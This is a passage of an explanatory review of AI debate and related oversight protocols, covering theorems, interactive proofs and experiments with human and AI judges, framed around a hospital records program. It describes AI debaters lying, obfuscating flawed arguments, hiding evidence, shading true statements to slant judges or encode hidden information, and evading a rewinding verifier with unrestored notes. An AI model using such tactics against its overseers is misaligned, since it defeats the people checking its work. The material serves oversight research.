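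It is better to let any one of these three models stop the approval, provided that somebody can then reproduce the problem, than to take a majority vote. The permission and usage models do not cover backups, so they would outvote the only model able to find the leak. In the vote on Colombian law, a single correct model was often outvoted. The hospital could still benefit from such a model, because a leak that one model has found is usually much easier to confirm than it was to find.

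The trial cannot score predictions about things that happen only with real patients, such as what staff do in an emergency, and all three models may omit the same route out of the building. The hospital should therefore divide its reviewers' time between the parts of the program where the models disagree and a random sample of the parts that all three rate as safe. Nothing else in the scheme would reveal an error that the models share.

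## Adversarial debate in theory

An error that every member of an ensemble shares can survive because no member gains anything by looking for it. Adversarial debate creates an incentive to look by rewarding one AI model for defeating an answer that another defends. A judge who knows less than either model decides the winner. Experiments must test whether this helps real judges, while the theory addresses what debate could achieve with sufficiently capable debaters and how capable they would have to be.

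### The debate game

The game comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the developer trains both models to win. After training, the developer can use the opening answers without running a debate.

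In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third, so the exchange should end only when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

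The debaters follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments, so the judge never sees everything relevant to vacations. If both debaters choose their best moves, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about their opening moves.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this holds, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, but training will reward the better liar on any kind of question where it fails. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and expect its truth to vary with the setting. They also require that debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. In the hospital, Bob may point to a row of the clearance table, but the judge must see the row itself in the live database.

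### Cutting a million steps down to one

Suppose the hospital's records program takes 2^20 steps, or about a million, to process a ward clerk's request for a psychiatric file. Alice claims that the program ends by refusing the request, and Bob claims that it displays the file. They agree on the contents of the computer's memory at the start. The hospital could settle the dispute by running the program, but debate also works for computations too long for the judge to repeat.

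Alice first states what the memory contains halfway through, after 524,288 steps. If her final result is wrong, either the midpoint does not follow from the start or the end does not follow from the midpoint. Bob picks the half to dispute, Alice states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After twenty rounds they are disputing a single step, which the judge can carry out and compare with what Alice said.

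If Alice told the truth throughout, every half that Bob can pick is correct, and so is the last step. If Alice's final result was false, Bob can always pick a half that contains an error, so the last step fails. To tell which half that is, Bob normally has to work out the true midpoint. Doubling the computation adds only one round, so a trillion steps would take forty rounds. The computation must be deterministic, because two honest debaters could state different midpoints if some steps were random.

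Alice could also write out the whole computation at once and let Bob point to the mistake, a technique known as cross-examination. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits the judge then has to read. For a logic circuit with 2^20 gates, Bob's pointer takes 20 bits. The judge reads those plus the disputed gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits out of more than a million.

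Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do better when the answer depends on every bit of the question. They assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. They also measure the judge's work in bits rather than time, and a person might need an afternoon to understand what 23 bits refer to.

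### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to find out how far debate can extend what a judge can decide. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual definition of a feasible computation. The class of problems the judge can decide then depends on how many statements the debaters make.

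| **Statements** | **Alice's claim is true if** | **Class of problems** |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge can work it out alone | P |
| One, by Alice | Alice has a statement that passes the judge's check | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Alice has a statement that survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, in turn | Alice can answer every reply until the end | PSPACE |

A problem belongs to PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. The theorem is that every such problem has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

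One such problem is to count the prime numbers below 2^100. Testing one number is quick, but there are about 10^30 numbers to test. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after a hundred rounds they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge checks that the counts add up in each round, then tests that number.

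The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally.
- The judge applies a fixed check without error, and nothing else in the exchange influences the verdict.
- The question has a precise definition, so that a chain of replies always ends in something the judge can check.

The result also leaves open whether training would produce debaters who play this way. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge does not by itself limit what debate can settle.

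### Limiting the honest debater's work

Unlimited computing power is the least realistic of these assumptions, and dropping it may favour the dishonest debater. If a lie takes little computation to produce but an astronomically long computation to refute, an honest debater with limited computing power will lose.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other picks a step, and the judge checks that step. Some steps may call for human judgement, but the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

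One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice searches the literature, excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and analyses the rest. For each exclusion, she predicts what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks human raters whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

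Because people's answers vary, the theorem for this version also requires that if the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance of a "yes" at the end shifts by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements then depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument. A true claim wins at least 60 per cent of the time and a false one at most 40 per cent, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

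The number of human judgements is constant, but it can be large. The published protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 human answers to the disputed question, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. This is roughly 20 million when *K* = 1. A tighter proof could probably lower the figure, but the current theorem shows only that the number of human judgements does not grow with the task.

The protocol has other limits that better constants would not remove. Alice must be able to write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Both debaters must predict human judgements accurately. The raters' answers also define what is correct, so if most people would overlook a flaw in a caffeine study, the protocol treats the study as sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions.

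### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing everything out takes a lot of work, and halving avoids this by letting Alice fill in details only where Bob asks. But Bob then has to know where to ask. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is an error somewhere, but neither can feasibly find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) credits Beth Barnes with describing the problem in 2020, after it arose in empirical work on debate.

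Their illustration uses a number that is the product of two large primes, say of 300 digits each. Quick tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but to find it Bob would have to factor the number, which is infeasible at this size. If Bob guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten again, so he would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

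In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. But in the recursive game Bob has to attack the argument that Alice chose, and many questions have no independent test that a judge could follow. Bob could face the same problem with the records program. He might know that a check is missing because the program answers requests too quickly to be checking every clearance, but be unable to say which of thousands of harmless-looking routes omits it.

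This contradicts the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Alice can lie easily and Bob cannot refute her. If the judge always sides with Alice when Bob fails to find the error, training will teach Alice to write such arguments. If the judge always sides with Bob instead, Alice will lose even when her long argument is sound.

### Prover-estimator debate

The same paper proposes a solution, first circulated in 2025, in which Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the error.

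1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together.
3. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the original claim was too high or too low, given the new estimates. The payment depends on the size of the discrepancy, and Alice loses if it lies in the other direction.
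4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice uses the ten ranges again, and neither debater can tell which one contains the factor. Bob gives each range a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors. If Alice picks a range and bets that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Alice therefore earns nothing by hiding the error from both debaters.

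An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could defeat any argument by doubting every part of it a little. The bets therefore grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that when an evasive Bob is caught, Alice gains more than she lost in all earlier rounds. This works if the argument is "ρ-stable". In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

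For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies find this. To overturn the majority, errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies. If errors always affect a random quarter of them, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4.

For a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, the main theorem has two parts:

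- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, Alice can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice there is a Bob who keeps Alice's average earnings to at most the share of questions Alice answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. Stability is not required.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it does not reward false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

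The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it does not show that any single verdict is correct. Its numerical requirements are also severe. With ρ = 4 and six levels, the paper's result on training guarantees 95 per cent correct answers only if the two conditions hold on all but about six questions in ten million. The paper describes the computation Bob needs as comparable to Alice's, but the upper bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims per level. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion. The proof that a suitable Bob exists constructs one using the correct answers, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

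Stability also rules out the kind of claim that matters most to the hospital. "No user can read a record outside their clearance" is true only if every route is safe. Suppose Alice divides the routes into ten groups, and each group has a 0.1 probability of being unsafe, but no two are ever unsafe at once. Then one group is always unsafe and the claim is always false, which makes ρ equal to 10, the number of subclaims. Roughly one debate in ρ^d provides a useful training signal. With six levels, training would therefore need on the order of a million debates for the hospital's claim, compared with about 4,000 for the drug. A million is also the number it would need if Bob guessed at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

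### One prover that nobody has to trust

All these theorems protect the judge only if at least one of the two debaters plays honestly. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and return to an older idea, the interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a single untrusted prover and will probably reject a false claim, no matter how the prover behaves.

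Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that interactive proofs can handle everything in PSPACE without Bob, but that theorem applies only to computations with a complete mathematical definition. The debate theorem still holds when the computation consults a "black box", such as human judgement or a live database, while the interactive proof theorem fails.

No single-prover method can cover all computations that use a black box, because when the result depends on every answer the box gives, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves mainly to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers change. The prover supplies a list of the black box's answers and proves that the rest of the computation produces the claimed result from this list. If the computation tolerates errors in 1 per cent of the answers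 and the result is false, more than 1 per cent of the list must be false. A verifier who checks 300 entries at random will then find at least one false entry more than 95 per cent of the time. The full protocols have to do more, because a later question to the black box may depend on earlier answers.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes when the verifier controls the machine the AI runs on. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. Since the model has no memory of the first question, it cannot tailor its second answer to it. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the verifier does not restore. In the paper's demonstration, the black box was a small program that recognised handwritten digits. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, although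 the largest computation would have consulted it 67 million times.

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This does not help with the records program. If one reviewer judges each of its 30,000 lines, changing a single answer can turn "safe" into "unsafe". If five reviewers judge each line, overturning the result takes changing three of the 150,000 answers, so the share that must change falls from one in 30,000 to one in 50,000. The verifier would therefore need more random checks.

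### Checks that people sometimes get wrong

Debate theorems and these single-prover protocols usually treat human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person who carries out the checks and sometimes gets them wrong. If the person executes a check correctly with probability at least *c*, and a correctly executed check exposes a false claim with probability at least *p*, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *cp*.

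The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by 1 − *cp* after each passed check. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once the score reaches 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this rule a false claim has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. The table assumes that the AI always answers adequately.

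| **Chance that a correct check exposes an unsafe program** | **Checks executed correctly** | **Passes needed** | **Guaranteed chance that a safe program is accepted** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 66 | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |

The first two rows would apply if the hospital's claim consisted of 20 requirements and the reviewer tested one at random each time. Testing all 20 would be less work. Random testing becomes worthwhile when a flaw anywhere is likely to make any given check fail, and part of a designer's job is to find such checks. One example is searching every disk for an invented patient's nonsense diagnosis, which can reveal a leak through a backup or a log even if nobody thought of either. The hospital would still have to justify its values for *c* and *p*, which the theorem takes as given.

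### True statements that add up to a slant

A judge can reach the right verdict and still have a distorted view. When defending a sound program, the AI may choose true statements that make the hospital want more of the same developer's software. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) mathematically study this freedom to choose among true statements, using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts human judgements.

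The judge accepts any prediction that is close enough, so Alice can shift each prediction slightly up or down without losing the debate. The directions of these shifts can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift's size. If Alice halves the shift and debates four times as long, the transcript contains about as much of this information. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This gives the judge extra work and limits only the strategy they analyse.

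Holland and colleagues measure how much the transcript reveals, which may differ from how far it moves a judge's opinion. Even so, the result shows that checking each statement for accuracy does not control what the statements convey together. A stricter standard of accuracy would leave Alice less room to shade her statements, but she could still choose which truths to mention.

### Can debaters learn the judge's standard?

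Most of this theory describes debaters who already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask how debaters would learn this. In their model, the debaters know only a set of standards the judge might have. They see a series of questions, and after each debate they learn whether the judge thought the debate supported the proposed answer. They never learn the correct answer.

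They find cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the correct rule at all, although two cooperating debaters would learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. This is probably because a debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to choose arguments on which the judge's verdict would be informative. Cooperating debaters can show the judge whichever exchange would best distinguish between the remaining standards.

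Each error by the judge can also cause more than one mistake by the learner. For any *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on which *k* wrong verdicts can force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to something like a thousand wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of mistakes stays close to the number of wrong labels when there are many wrong labels. These are worst cases, and learners may make fewer mistakes on real problems.

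Lechner and colleagues also question the emphasis on PSPACE. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by having learned more about the world, and doubt that any system will solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. Their view seems right for most questions a hospital would ask. The dispute about the clerk's request was about a computation, but a dispute about how nurses will use the program in an emergency depends on facts that repeated halving would not supply.

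### How Hegelian is AI debate?

Debate looks like the Hegelian inquirer, in which two parties give opposing readings of the same data and an onlooker tries to form a view that incorporates both. Ian Mitroff and Murray Turoff add, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book on the Delphi method, that the data alone support neither side, so the procedure brings out the assumptions that make each reading seem obvious.

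Mason tried this in a company whose executives had split into two groups with opposing plans for its survival. He interviewed both groups and displayed their assumptions side by side, which nobody had done before. Then he showed the executives, who had thought they were arguing about the figures, that each item of operating data, such as profit and rate of return, could support either plan. After a heated debate about the assumptions, they drew up a new plan that encompassed the old ones. The case is encouraging, but there was no comparison group and no way to know whether the new plan was better.

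Mitroff and Turoff distinguish this procedure from a courtroom, where each side brings whatever evidence and arguments it likes, and evidence becomes hard to separate from argument. AI debate is closer to the courtroom, because Alice and Bob choose what to reveal and the judge picks one of them. Debate even penalises synthesis. In the vacation example, if Alice answers Bob's case for Bali by proposing Hawaii, she loses, because abandoning Alaska concedes that Bob's answer was better. In Mason's company, the aim was to reach a third proposal that both sides preferred.

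The judge's role also differs. In *Hegelian Inquiring System*, Churchman (1966) argues that an observation becomes objective only when somebody also observes the observer, and asks what observer could have the authority to fix the facts for everyone else. The debate theorems assume that the judge has this authority. Both debaters try to satisfy the judge's standard, and nobody in the game examines it.

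In these theorems, the verdict is trustworthy because the chain of reasoning ends in a step the judge can check. If that step is a computation, the guarantor is Leibnizian, and Bob's role is to find the invalid step. If it is a question to human raters, the chain ends in Lockean agreement. The debate theorems cover clear-cut problems, the kind for which Mitroff and Turoff consider conflict a time-consuming nuisance.

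The Hegelian label still has some merit, although on balance it describes the form of AI debate better than its guarantee, which is largely Leibnizian. When a computation consults a black box, a single prover cannot convince the verifier of every true result, but adding an opponent makes that possible, so the conflict contributes to the guarantee. It also means the judge does not need a "bigger" mind than the debaters, a requirement that was the main obstacle to using Churchman's design for oversight. An open-ended debate in ordinary language, where the judge decides who said the most useful true thing, may well reveal hidden assumptions as Mason's did, although the theorems do not apply to it.

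### Debating the records program

In the hospital example, Alice would defend the claim that no user can read a record outside their clearance. Bob needs only one exception to refute it, and a real exception is easy to demonstrate, so the debate can be short if Bob has a reason to search for one. He might say that a clerk can open a particular psychiatric file by requesting it just after a consultant has viewed it, because the program skips the clearance check on stored copies. The judge can try this on a test system without understanding stored copies.

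A longer debate helps when the judge cannot test the objection directly. Bob may claim that two lines in distant files combine to skip the check, and Alice may reply that an earlier function prevents it. They can then trace one request until they disagree about a single step. In a similar example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is running in production. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

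If Bob finds nothing, the value of the approval depends on how well Bob searches. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe programs because of Bob's objections. If Bob exposes 80 per cent of unsafe programs, a safe program is nearly five times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.95 / 0.20). If Bob is a copy of Alice, knows no more than she does about stored copies and exposes only 10 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and approval is very weak evidence that a program is safe. The zero-sum reward gives Bob a motive to find the flaw but not the knowledge to recognise it, so the hospital should plant known flaws and measure how many Bob catches.

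Bob also needs access to whatever the claim depends on, including the live clearance table and the backups, and should be free to dispute the claim itself. Suppose staff use the emergency override 200 times a month. One side could argue that this proves the clearances are too strict for urgent care, and the other that it proves staff are using the override to look at files they shouldn't see. If the judge has to choose a winner, the hospital will either loosen the clearances or restrict the override. A Hegelian over-observer could notice that both sides assume access must be decided before the file opens, and let doctors open it at once on condition that somebody reviews every override the next day.

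## Adversarial debate in experiments with judges

The debate theorems describe debaters who play almost perfectly and a judge who applies a fixed standard. In experiments, researchers use people and language models that don't meet these conditions, and measure how often the judge chooses the right answer. They usually show the judge a right and a wrong answer to a question whose answer is known, and put the judge at a disadvantage, either by withholding a text that the debaters can read or by choosing a judge less skilled than the debaters.

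Judges' accuracy after a debate means little on its own, so researchers compare it with their accuracy under other procedures. In the simplest, the judge answers alone. In another, called consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant one of two answers at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. This imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which a system argues as persuasively as it can for its answer, right or wrong, and nobody argues against it.

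### Judges who have not read the story

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long passage write a convincing argument for each of two answers. Judges who had not read the whole passage then saw both arguments, but this did not make them more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

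*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result from longer debates in which the judge took part. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and the questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop. A judge who gave the right answer probability *p* after *t* extra rounds scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, which rewarded honest probabilities and discouraged judges from reconstructing the story from quotations. Human debates revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

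The researchers ran the same comparison with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. The table shows how often the human judges were right. The 88 per cent figure follows from the other two human consultancy figures if consultants defended each answer equally often.

| **Who argues** | **Debate** | **Consultancy** | **Consultant defends the right answer** | **Consultant defends the wrong answer** |
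|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

When a person was the consultant, judges accepted right answers 88 per cent of the time and wrong ones 40 per cent of the time, a ratio of 2.2. In debates between people, they accepted right answers 84 per cent of the time and wrong ones 16 per cent, a ratio of about 5.3. With GPT-4, the ratio was higher for consultancy (5.7) than for debate (3.5), though the difference in accuracy was too small to rule out chance. GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges noticed, so they hardly needed an opponent to expose it. The case for debate therefore depends on AI systems becoming better at defending wrong answers, which they have since done.

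The human result has weaknesses. The team added consultancy four months after the debates began, with a somewhat different set of debaters, and the gap between 84 and 74 per cent barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). The judges' mistakes are more informative. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, which a better debater would presumably have found. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it more thoroughly.

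### Language models take both roles

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on questions of the same kind. With a debate, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

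The result for consultancy may be partly due to a gullible judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Such a judge's verdicts are almost worthless. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence matched how often it was right. They also trained the debaters to win, instead of only instructing them to, and added more consultancy baselines, including one in which the judge heard a separate consultant for each answer. Debate was still the only method in which stronger models made the judge significantly more accurate.

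In all these experiments, the judge could not read the story in question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy in which the consultant was randomly assigned a side, but it consistently beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. A judge who has not read a story can only guess, so debaters can help a great deal by quoting the missing facts, even if their arguments are poor. When the judge can see the whole problem, debate has to make up for the judge's lack of skill, and quoting the problem does not do that.

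The hospital has both problems. If the clearance table is wrong, a debater can show the reviewers the faulty row and they will understand it immediately. But showing them the line that skips the check on stored copies won't help until someone explains what the line does. The early experiments are good evidence for using debate to point out errors that reviewers can recognize, but weak evidence for using it to explain errors they can't recognize on their own.

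### A benchmark that rewards honesty

Consultancy with a randomly assigned side is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Half the time the judge hears only the wrong side, so hearing both sides is almost certain to help more. The judge's accuracy can also be a misleading measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows this with a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so a judge could be that accurate without checking anything.

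They propose to measure how much better an AI system does by telling the truth. Let *p*⊤ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the system argue for it, and *p*⊥ the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the system argue for that instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥

If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the benchmark score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This equals log(0.8 / 0.6), so the benchmark uses the same ratio that expresses the worth of a verdict, but with degrees of belief instead of acceptance rates. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero.

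In a small trial on 100 school mathematics questions, some of the arguing models had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. Debate gave the strongest incentive to tell the truth. Consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the AI or read a single argument without replying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that conversation let the consultant persuade the judge to dismiss its doubts. The number of turns made no significant difference, perhaps because school problems are too easy to need long arguments. The method also depends on models that lie competently when instructed, and GPT-4's record as a dishonest consultant is a reason for caution.

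### Judges who begin with an opinion

People who evaluate an AI system usually start out leaning towards one answer. They may hold a view on the question or assume that the system is usually right, and confirmation bias then leads them to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people who each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult an AI model, GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. The model's own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for both answers.

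Talking to the model raised people's accuracy, but only to 71 per cent, when copying its answers would have given them 75 per cent. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall. It did make people less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and an exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Oversight is meant to catch those errors, but because the model's answers are right three times in four, extra scepticism also leads people to reject some correct ones.

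In 72 conversations, people got the answer right even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. Independent research was a less reliable safeguard, since in a second study, people who searched online after reading the system's answer became more confident in it even when it was wrong.

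Debate faces a harder test when judges already hold strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, after consultancy with a single AI adviser. The worst result was among judges with mainstream views whose consultant argued against their initial answer. Their accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent because the consultant talked some of them out of correct answers.

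Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will probably also be wrong about the effect of US policy on them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three short turns each, and each judge saw a single debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

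The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its rise may be a return to the average. The groups finished nine points apart, and with only about 90 judges in one and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce that gap. Even at face value, 57.6 per cent means a right answer was 1.4 times as likely to win as a wrong one, compared with 5.3 times in Michael's debates. Michael's judges had no prior opinion and could see genuine quotations, whereas Carro's had to choose between two assertions about a subject they did not know.

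Pooling judges' votes helped more. When groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. One would expect this from Condorcet's theorem, since debate had raised the average judge's accuracy from below one half to above it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

### AI judges and what they do with a critic

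Carro's AI judges were less consistent. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance) and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. In other trials, the models were told to hold a false belief and most stuck to it, but this may only show that they follow instructions.

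*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that, on questions about popular misconceptions, the judge's accuracy rose with its general capability, while the strength of the debaters made little difference. Of the study's four oversight games, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but success declined in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

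Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a more exact account in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They hid nothing from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Neither copy had to defend an answer it did not choose. They compared this debate with a consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution unopposed. The scores combine how well the judge recognised right solutions and how well it recognised wrong ones.

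| **Debater and judge** | **Task** | **Gain from debate over consultancy** |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points, not significant |

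In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had the critic's response, tending simply to report the disagreement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. But the explanation makes sense, since a judge can gain nothing from a critic that has no information the judge lacks.

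The benefit came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Their approval rate for these fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. For example, if a judge accepts 85 per cent of right solutions and 35 per cent of wrong ones, the ratio is 2.4. Accepting only 26 per cent of wrong solutions would raise it to 3.3. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. When the hospital tests its AI critic on planted flaws, it should therefore also count how many flaws the reviewers find without the critic, and check whether they test what it reports.

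### What training does to the debaters

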